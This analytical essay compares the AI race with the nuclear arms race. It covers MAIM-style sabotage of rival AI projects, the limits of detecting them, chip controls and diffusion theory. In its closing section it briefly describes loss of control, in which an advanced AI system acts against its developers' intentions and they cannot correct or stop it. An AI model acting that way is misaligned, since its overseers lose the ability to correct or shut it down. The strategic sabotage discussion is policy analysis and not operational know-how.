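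So far the advantage looks real but limited. The NSA and two other agencies said that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". A countermeasure also existed already, since the US standards agency NIST had published encryption methods in 2024 that were designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these methods, and about 70% of British internet traffic already uses this kind of protection. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, which they had not expected to do for several years.

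The discovery also suggests that such a lead will be short. Two competing companies found the weaknesses separately, and they argue that slowing research would not stop adversaries from finding them too. The NSA had asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). If Chinese laboratories are about seven months behind, they might find the weaknesses around the middle of 2027, just as the two companies finish switching.

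Governments will take longer to adopt new encryption. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the deadline for American federal agencies has moved from 2035 to 2030, and some military equipment will need new hardware. A country that found the weaknesses in mid-2027 could have about three years to use them against the slowest systems. New encryption also cannot protect messages that spies have already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

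The next discovery may be harder to counter. Cryptographers had spent about a decade preparing for quantum computers, so a replacement was ready when AI found a different problem. Nobody has a replacement ready for submarines if they suddenly become detectable. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced that the weaknesses existed, which gave China and Russia a reason to upgrade too. A government that wanted to exploit its lead would have kept quiet, as Britain did while reading German Enigma messages in the Second World War.

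### Why a false fear is still dangerous

Leaders act on what they believe about their weapons, so a country can become dangerous if they wrongly conclude that it is about to lose its deterrent. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both make this point in the volume that contains Fearon's chapter. Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Brundage warns that a state with this fear may feel it has to strike first.

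Most frightened governments would probably respond less drastically, but their response could still raise the risk of war. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every five years, and its leaders have a 0.1% chance of launching in response to each. Over twenty years, the risk of an accidental war is about 0.4%. If fear of a rival's AI makes the leaders ten times as likely to launch, the risk rises to about 4%, even if the rival could never have disarmed the country.

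Something like this happened in 1983. In March, President Reagan announced that he wanted a shield against nuclear missiles, and the United States was about to station missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet intelligence was already searching worldwide for signs of a surprise attack. That September, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Reagan's shield was never built, and historians still argue about how close the two sides came to war that year.

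A frightened government may also give machines more control over its weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. He adds that people often trust a new technology more than it deserves. An AI system for detecting missile launches would have to learn largely from simulated attacks, and an officer who trusted it completely might not question a false alarm as Petrov did. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

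The leading country therefore has a reason to want its rival's deterrent to look safe, even if it wants to dominate. Rehman advises American officials to tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons. Fearon thinks the best response to improving first-strike technology is to make second-strike forces more robust, though he admits that the resulting arms race would be costly and dangerous. A lagging country with less time or money might instead try to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Pimpale thinks this could work only if the country acted before the gap became too large.

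## Attacking a rival's project before it succeeds

A country that fears a rival's AI project could attack it instead of trying to catch up. Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes since 1945. They decided against attacking other great powers, and every strike that seriously damaged a nuclear weapons programme hit a country that did not yet have the bomb.

### Whom governments were willing to attack

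In a memorandum of January 1946, months after Hiroshima, General Groves wrote that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later led the British campaign for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb.

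Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if ordered to. The White House disowned the speech, the Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

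Principle was only part of the reason the United States refused to attack. NSC 68, the government's main strategy review of 1950, concluded, as the Harmon committee had, that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. By the time the United States had enough bombs to make surrender more likely, the Soviet Union could retaliate.

The Kennedy and Johnson administrations thought harder about attacking China. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next spring concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify a dangerous attack. In September 1964 Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch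 an unprovoked attack, and China tested one a month later. An attack might have failed anyway. American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so the planners could easily have chosen the wrong plant.

Smaller countries had less protection. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor that Syria was secretly building in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which grew from about 500 people to 7,000, according to one of its scientists. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years.

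### From nuclear programmes to AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to treat each other's AI projects in a similar way. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and that its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals. Both dangers give rivals reason to stop the project, and they have the means to do so because advanced AI depends on huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for dominance.

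They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It also applies to countries further behind. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expect Russia to react much as China would, even though Russia has little chance of developing superintelligence first.

The responses they describe form an escalation ladder. A worried state would start with espionage, to find out what its rival was doing. It might then sabotage the project covertly, and later mount open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes on data centres are near the top, for use if everything else fails.

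Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make this less dangerous. States should tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how they would respond. They should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and develop ways to disrupt a project without missiles. Inspections could help them distinguish a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that answers customers' questions.

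Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction (MAD), despite the similar name. MAD deters countries from using weapons they already have, while MAIM is meant to deter them from acquiring a capability. That makes MAIM a form of counter-proliferation, like the attacks on Iraq and Iran. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends MAIM, also makes the comparison with Iran.

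| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | The development of superintelligence |
| When a state would carry it out | After an attack has begun | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What the target would lose | Its cities | Its AI project, at least for a while |
| What the threat requires | A second-strike force | Good intelligence and a way to disrupt the project |

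Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make MAD stable, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone retaliates, and it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This is a fair reply, but it means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work, and that the relevant evidence is the much patchier record of attacks on nuclear programmes.

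### When an attack is worthwhile

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the rival's project will bring it dominance, $L$ the loss if it does, and $e$ the share of that risk that sabotage would remove. Let $K$ be the cost of the operation, $r$ the probability that it escalates to a major war, and $E$ the harm from such a war. An attack is worthwhile if

$$e \times \pi \times L > K + r \times E.$$

Suppose a country thinks its rival's project has a 30% chance of making the rival dominant. It sets the loss from being dominated at 100 and the harm from a major war at 300. These numbers are all made up.

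| | Covert cyber sabotage | Missile strikes on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ (share of the risk removed) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gain, $e \times \pi \times L$ | 6 | 21 |
| $K$ (cost of the operation) | 1 | 3 |
| $r$ (chance of a major war) | 1% | 25% |
| Total cost, $K + r \times E$ | 4 | 78 |
| Is it worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The country should sabotage the project covertly but not fire missiles at it. Even if the project were certain to bring dominance, the gain from missile strikes would be 70, which is still less than the loss from them. At the original 30% chance of dominance, the strikes would make sense only if the chance of a major war were below 6%. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because the mild, believable responses may not stop a determined rival, and the stronger ones that probably would are hard to believe.

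In the volume edited for RAND and Perry World House (Kreps and colleagues), Karl Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of the condition. Protecting a project lowers $e$, and in the example covert sabotage stops being worthwhile once $e$ falls below about 13%. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour this approach and want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Threatening retaliation raises the expected loss from escalation, $r \times E$.

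Reassurance lowers $L$. If the country in the example came to believe that American dominance would be only half as bad as it had feared, its gain from covert sabotage would fall to 3 and it would leave the project alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game, in which the leader tries to show that it would respect its rival's sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But by then nothing would hold the leader to its word. One suggestion is to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though the rival would have to trust that the training had worked and that nobody would undo it.

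The condition also omits whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A leader who expects a war anyway will count less of its harm as a result of attacking now. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists this belief among the four main variables in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a study of how the development of AGI could lead to preventive war. The other three, which are the expected shift in power and the effectiveness and cost of an attack, correspond roughly to the terms above.

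### How likely is it that MAIM would hold?

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
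| China therefore attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM stops the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The same numbers give a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. So for every three cases in which sabotage works, there would be two in which it leads to a confrontation that neither side has agreed to end. Delaney's figures are rough personal estimates, but that ratio is a reason to worry about relying on MAIM.

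The objections to MAIM mostly concern his second premise. They are about what China could see, what it would count as a threat, how much an attack would achieve and whether it would dare to attack.

### Could a rival see it coming?

The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb test from radioactive dust. An American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected the dust on a paper filter on 3 September 1949, five days after the test. More than a hundred earlier alarms had turned out to have natural causes, but this time chemists found fresh fission products and worked out roughly when the explosion had happened. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

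An AI system that crosses an important threshold leaves no physical trace like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Even that detection came only after the Soviet Union had built a bomb, years earlier than the CIA expected. Detection at that point was good enough for MAD, which only requires each side to know that the other is armed, but it would be too late for MAIM, which depends on stopping a rival's project before it succeeds.

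Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives several reasons to expect similar failures with AI. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. American officials were reportedly surprised in January 2025 when DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. Progress could also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and many separate laboratories might contribute to it. A rival would also have good reason to resist spying on its progress, because the same spying could be used to steal its technology.

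Missing a real bid for superintelligence or attacking an ordinary project could be disastrous. Suppose an intelligence agency is watching 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid. It recognises the real one 90% of the time and wrongly flags each of the others 10% of the time. On average, it will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of any attacks based on its warnings would hit the wrong target.

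Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that their proposals would help, since states wanting to avoid mistaken attacks would have a reason to accept inspections. The first point is right, because frightened governments would misread each other anyway. The second depends on whether inspections start before the attacks do, because until then a policy of sabotaging threatening projects makes each misreading more harmful.

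### Is there a clear red line?

A nuclear attack is obvious, but a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. They distinguish this from the current use of AI to assist human researchers.

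This threshold is better than "AGI", which nobody can date, but it is still not sharp. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and people could hand over the rest of the research gradually. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether humans were still making the important decisions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for autonomous AI research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may not show whether AI research is about to accelerate out of control.

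Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO countries, who are probably more cautious because they do not know what would get them shot down.

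Both examples involve acts that everyone already regards as hostile. Training a better AI model is a normal business activity, and several leading companies openly plan to automate their research. If a Chinese official warned that "excessive" automation would bring a response, American companies might sincerely believe they had not reached that point. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that mild sabotage could itself show where the limit is. This could work, but a company might easily mistake covert sabotage for a technical fault or a criminal attack and miss the warning.

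Rapid AI progress would make the problem worse. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) lists conditions that MAIM would have to meet, including that rivals can step in before the dangerous system exists. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he worries that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections are for months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if those projections are wrong. An earlier line would leave more time to react, but it would also forbid more of the ordinary research that companies want to do.

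### Would sabotage delay the project enough?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, object that a country gains little by giving in to the threat of sabotage. Stopping its project would leave it no better off than having the project sabotaged, and if it continues, it might succeed. A country that cares only about reaching superintelligence should therefore continue. MAD does not have this problem, because a country that refrains from attacking avoids the destruction of its own cities.

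In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some countries might race anyway, but argue that MAIM would still be useful. The leader would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. It might also choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and if it didn't, its rivals would know more about its intentions. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the name suggests, because MAIM would make superintelligence slower and more expensive to build without assuring that anyone's project malfunctioned.

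A delay could still matter a lot, since the American lead in released models is only about seven months. If sabotage delayed American laboratories by six months while Chinese ones kept working, almost all of that lead would disappear. But the United States could sabotage Chinese projects in return, and if both lost six months, the gap would stay the same. China would then gain only time to negotiate or protect itself.

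Repeated attacks might also become less effective. Companies could spread training over many sites or move it underground, though Delaney notes that computing power is now very centralised and that protecting it would take a long time. Iraq's reaction to the loss of Osirak shows that an attack can make a target more determined and harder to find. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would rather the United States and China rely on mutual restraint and resilience than on threats of preventive war.

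### Would anyone attack a nuclear-armed state?

A Chinese attack on American data centres would be an attack on a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Missile strikes would be more dangerous. Delaney believes the United States could not be sure that a strike by China's long-range missiles was non-nuclear, so American commanders might assume it was nuclear while the missiles were in the air. China's leaders could reasonably decide to accept the risk of American dominance rather than attack.

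Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, which would justify sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, as they did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how governments would justify an attack, but the target's willingness to retaliate depends on its own view of who started the conflict. Americans who regarded their laboratories as private companies doing research would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

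History gives some support to both sides. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their shared border, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. The Soviet Union never attacked, even though China had only a small arsenal. In June 2025, drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia destroyed bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear force, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so its attack is weak evidence of what a country at peace would risk. Data centres have also been attacked in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

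China might not want to attack anyway. Mueller suggests it could prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then copy the results, which fits how Chinese laboratories reportedly see themselves. If that is China's strategy, an attack would sabotage its own source of ideas. Russia would lose less from an attack because it has no comparable AI industry, so it may be the more likely saboteur.

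Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a country would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. Their conclusion fits the nuclear record well. Groves, Matthews and Anderson wanted to protect an American advantage, and Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq and Syria. A country that is ahead usually has more ways to attack and less to fear from retaliation.

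Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. The options it lists for study include strikes on Chinese data centres. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops AGI first, which would end a Chinese monopoly with much less risk of war.

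### What a lead is worth if rivals will attack it

If MAIM is sound, a large lead is worth less than it seems, because it invites an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more generally that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. Other states have strong reason to fight to stop superintelligence if it would bring decisive military power, and there is much less reason to hurry if it would not.

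In the worked example, the leader values dominance at 100 and would suffer as much from a major war as its rival. Without sabotage, a 30% chance of dominance is worth 30. Covert sabotage cuts the chance to 24% and adds a 1% risk of war, so the bid is worth 21. If the leader expects missile strikes, its chance of dominance falls to 9% and the risk of war is 25%, so the bid is worth −66. MAIM therefore removes about a third of the bid's value if rivals will use only covert sabotage, and makes the value negative if they will use missiles.

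Most of the criticism suggests that rivals would stop at covert sabotage. A leader that believes this will still want to pull ahead, though it could misjudge how frightened its rival is. The threat of attack also applies only to some kinds of lead. A country a few months ahead in useful software does not threaten anyone's survival, but one that has just automated its AI research might, so rivals have the strongest reason to destroy the lead that would be most valuable to its owner.

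A leader also has to decide how well to protect its own AI projects. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the strictest cybersecurity for AI projects, since some vulnerability reassures rivals and gives them an alternative to missiles. People who would rather have the United States race should want data centres to be as secure as possible. But weak security would also let governments, and possibly criminals, steal the leader's models.

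*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Better security removes both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

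## A weapon compared with a general-purpose technology

Racing to be first and attacking a rival's project both make most sense if one country can get AI at a particular moment while others still lack it. The atomic bomb was like this. Many critics of the nuclear comparison think AI is different because it is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy and benefits that depend on wide adoption. If they are right, asking who will get AI first may make little sense, as it would for electricity.

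### How a bomb differs from AI

These are the differences that most affect what a lead is worth.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | AI | Effect on a lead in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Destruction, and the threat of it | Most kinds of work, civilian and military | A country can lead in one use and trail in another |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies | The government may not control its country's lead |
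| How others copy it | They need their own uranium or plutonium for every bomb | They copy a file, then need chips to run it | Theft or open release can end a lead in days |
| Whether outsiders can count the inputs | Fairly well | Chips partly, algorithms hardly at all | Rivals can misjudge the size of the lead |
| Whether a threshold is visible | Yes, a test explosion | No agreed threshold | Rivals can disagree about who is ahead |
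| Where the value comes from | Mostly from having it | Mostly from using it | A country with weaker models can still gain more |

The last row matters most. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call the strategic value of nuclear weapons binary, since even an old and crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. They think the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as it does for engines or aircraft carriers. An AI system also has value only if someone uses it, whereas a bomb can protect a country for decades while it sits in storage.

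*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, made an early version of the argument about thresholds. It also argued that physicists already understood the principles of fission when the Manhattan Project began, so most of the remaining work was engineering, whereas AI researchers had no comparable understanding of intelligence. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later regulated. In about 2019, they doubted that AI would attract money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $30 billion in today's terms, but Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) puts American and Chinese spending at hundreds of billions.

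### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the most developed theory of what a lead in a general-purpose technology is worth. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* studies three industrial revolutions and argues that the country that spread the new technology through its whole economy came out ahead, even when another country had invented more of it.

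In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding argues that one country can rarely keep all the important inventions in a field like electricity or computing to itself. He says the productivity gains come later, as thousands of ordinary businesses work out how to use the inventions. Businesses can do this faster if the country has many competent engineers, so broad technical education matters more than a few brilliant inventors. Ding contrasts this with the "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries.

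Ding uses Japan as a cautionary example. In the late 1980s Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. Instead, its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding compares Japan's total factor productivity, or how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, with America's in two groups of industries. Japan's productivity grew about as fast as America's in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it heavily. This is good evidence that Japan's problem was adoption, because a failure of invention should have shown up in the industries that made the technology.

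Another possible explanation is that Japan's property and stock market bubble burst at the start of the 1990s, and businesses with bad debts had less money to spend on computers. The makers of technology exported much of what they produced, so a slump at home would have hurt them less. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample. But the bubble probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and Ding's account fits the Soviet Union as well. He notes that the Soviets pioneered some innovations but lacked the decentralised markets that would have spread them. They could copy the American bomb in four years because a bomb needs only a few secret plants, but they never caught up in computing, which needed thousands of businesses to change how they worked.

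For AI, the theory implies that a lead in the best models may be worth less to an economy than a lead in using them. Suppose the leading country's AI raises productivity by 30% wherever people use it, and its rival's older models raise it by 25%. If the leader uses AI in 20% of its economy and the rival uses it in 40%, overall productivity rises by 6% in the leading country and 10% in the rival. The leader would have to use AI in a third of its economy to match the rival's gain. These numbers are made up, but a few months' lead in models could easily matter less than several years' lead in adoption.

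Ding therefore thinks Washington worries too much about stopping inventions from leaking to China and should do more to get AI into American businesses. Beijing's "AI+" policy is closer to his advice, though he doubts the Communist Party can carry it out. Central planning can build high-speed railways, but small and medium-sized companies adopt a general-purpose technology mostly in response to markets.

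His theory is also narrower than some people who cite it assume. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said the book explains how technology helped Britain become the most productive economy, but not everything about its rise as a great power. The theory is therefore little help in judging whether a short lead in AI could decide a war.

### Can a country keep AI to itself?

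*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the spread of AI is much harder to prevent than the spread of nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so the United States can share civilian technology with nearly 50 countries on terms meant to keep them from building a bomb. AI has no similar division between peaceful and dangerous uses, because a system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. Private development makes AI even harder to control. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, compared with two built by governments.

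Klyman and Piliero overstate the separation between civilian and military nuclear technology. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium, and France separates plutonium to use in its power stations. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

They conclude that governments should limit what countries do with AI and worry less about who has it. One of their examples is the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres near the other side's ships without limiting the ships themselves. They suggest a similar duty to notify the other side before large training runs. An agreement like this avoids the main problem with the Baruch Plan because it doesn't require the leader to give up its lead or the follower to accept being permanently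 behind. But it would do little to reassure a country that feared what its rival's AI could do.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. The American military, by contrast, holds its nuclear weapons to a standard called "surety", which requires them to be safe, secure and under positive control. She argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts think, they deserve the same protection, but she isn't sure this is feasible. Wide distribution also shortens a lead, because AI companies, unlike the United States with its bombs, sell access to their models, which makes distillation possible.

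*The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs that Minval published in Russian, makes some of the same points. Gibbons quotes its claim that the nuclear world has nothing like the release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Its more original argument is that people overrate nuclear controls. Nine countries have the bomb, far fewer than the 15 to 25 President Kennedy thought possible by the mid-1970s, but treaties were only part of the reason. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under intense American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it.

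This history suggests that a leading country can keep a technology from states that depend on that country for protection or trade. South Korea risked losing American military support by seeking nuclear weapons. China does not rely on the United States for its defence, so the relative success of non-proliferation is poor evidence that Washington could stop China from developing advanced AI.

The essay also notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. It warns that governments will be slow to regulate as a result, but the lack of such an event could also make a lead last longer. Stalin began his crash programme only after Hiroshima, and a government that has seen no such demonstration may not realise it needs to hurry.

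### Chips as fissile material

One reply to the critics is that AI does have an input that governments can control. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and advanced chips may be the equivalent for AI. Klyman and Piliero accept this part of the comparison, and note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a system modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only countries with adequate AI regulation could have powerful chips.

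Horowitz and Kahn disagree. Smugglers have already brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn eventually to make their own, and point out that better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

The improvement in algorithms is an important difference from uranium. Bomb designers learned to use less fissile material, but physics limited how far they could go. In AI, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. Let $R$ be the leader's advantage in computing power, $a$ the factor by which better algorithms reduce the amount needed each year, and $g$ the factor by which the follower's own computing power grows each year. If the follower has the same algorithms, it can match the leader's current model after

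$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (a g)}\ \text{years}.$$

The United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, by current estimates. If algorithms improve threefold each year, China would need about two and a half years to match a given American capability, even if it never got another chip. If its computing power also doubled every year, it would need about a year and a half. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival's access to a particular capability, but they probably can't preserve a monopoly on it. By the time the rival catches up, the leader will have advanced further. Whether the delay is enough depends on whether the leader needs to stay ahead or to stop its rival from ever reaching some dangerous level.

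In other ways, chips are easier to use as a means of control than uranium. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but chips become outdated within a few, so a country needs a steady supply. It needs chips to run models as well as to train them, so chip controls can slow adoption as well as invention. On Ding's own theory, that makes them somewhat more useful than he allows. The controls matter less for everyday uses, where a small model on older chips may be good enough.

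### When a few months are enough

The critics' argument about gradual value also has exceptions. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told the Harvard Gazette that the AI race has no finish line, and compared AI models to cars that keep getting faster. Most drivers gain nothing from a car that can go 500 miles an hour instead of 100, but a racing driver does. He thinks the same kind of advantage matters in cybersecurity and espionage, where the second-best AI model "just may not work".

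The browser-attack test of Kimi K3 is some evidence for this, since the model never took full control despite ranking just behind the best American models. An attack either succeeds or fails, so a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in results, even if performance improves gradually.

A general-purpose technology can also lead to a specific weapon. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, finds that electricity changed war directly, through communications and many other applications, and indirectly, by making industry more productive so that a country could build more weapons. The atomic bomb depended on electricity, which the Oak Ridge enrichment plants used on a scale that Germany could not match.

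This example supports both sides. It shows that a general-purpose technology can produce a decisive weapon, but the American advantage came from decades of building power stations and had little to do with having electricity first. A lead of a few months is more likely to matter for capabilities that are mostly software, such as code-breaking. The missile shield Pimpale describes would need factories and rockets as well as good AI, so a rival would have years to respond.

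### If AI automates research

Past general-purpose technologies spread slowly. The first American power station for public customers opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around the motors to get most of the benefit. AI could spread faster because it can do some of the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting a company's software. If it can replace some of the engineers whom Ding considers essential, a country with fewer engineers would be at less of a disadvantage.

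The more serious challenge to Ding's theory is that AI might have large effects without spreading first. A company that automated its own AI research could improve its models very quickly while the rest of the economy had barely changed. Only a handful of laboratories would have to adopt the technology, and they are already its most eager users. The leader would still need chips for experiments and factories to turn new designs into weapons or goods, so the economic benefits might arrive slowly even if the research advanced quickly.

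Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call superintelligence an "ambiguous and unproven concept". The concession matters because the Commission and Aschenbrenner want a race to AGI or superintelligence, so showing that current AI resembles electricity does not answer them. The critics would also have to show that AI will keep resembling electricity once it can do research.

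### Which nuclear lessons survive

If AI remains an ordinary general-purpose technology, Wright and Trump are wrong to think that the first country to reach some threshold wins. The second country could buy, copy or build slightly weaker models and still become richer by using them better. The Manhattan Project would also be a poor model for policy, because the kind of secret crash programme that can produce a weapon can't teach millions of people to use a new tool. The leader also couldn't expect a four-year monopoly on technology that its own companies are trying to sell.

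The objection is much weaker against lessons about how governments behave. Whatever kind of technology AI is, the Americans could overestimate a Chinese AI programme as they overestimated the German bomb programme, and a country that is behind will still distrust an agreement that keeps it behind. This lends some support to Hatz's view that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Fearon's argument also still holds, since a country that grew rich by adopting AI widely would still be vulnerable to its rival's nuclear weapons.

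A general lead in AI would not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who argues that a lead would be decisive has to name a capability, such as finding submarines or automating research, and explain why a rival a few months behind could not get it in time to respond.

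## Whether the leader controls what it builds

The first country to reach a decisive AI capability would benefit only if it could control the system. People who reason from the Manhattan Project can easily overlook this, because an atomic bomb does nothing until someone uses it. Advanced AI also carries a danger of loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. A country that won the race and then lost control of a superintelligence might be worse off than if it had come second.

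### The calculation about the atmosphere

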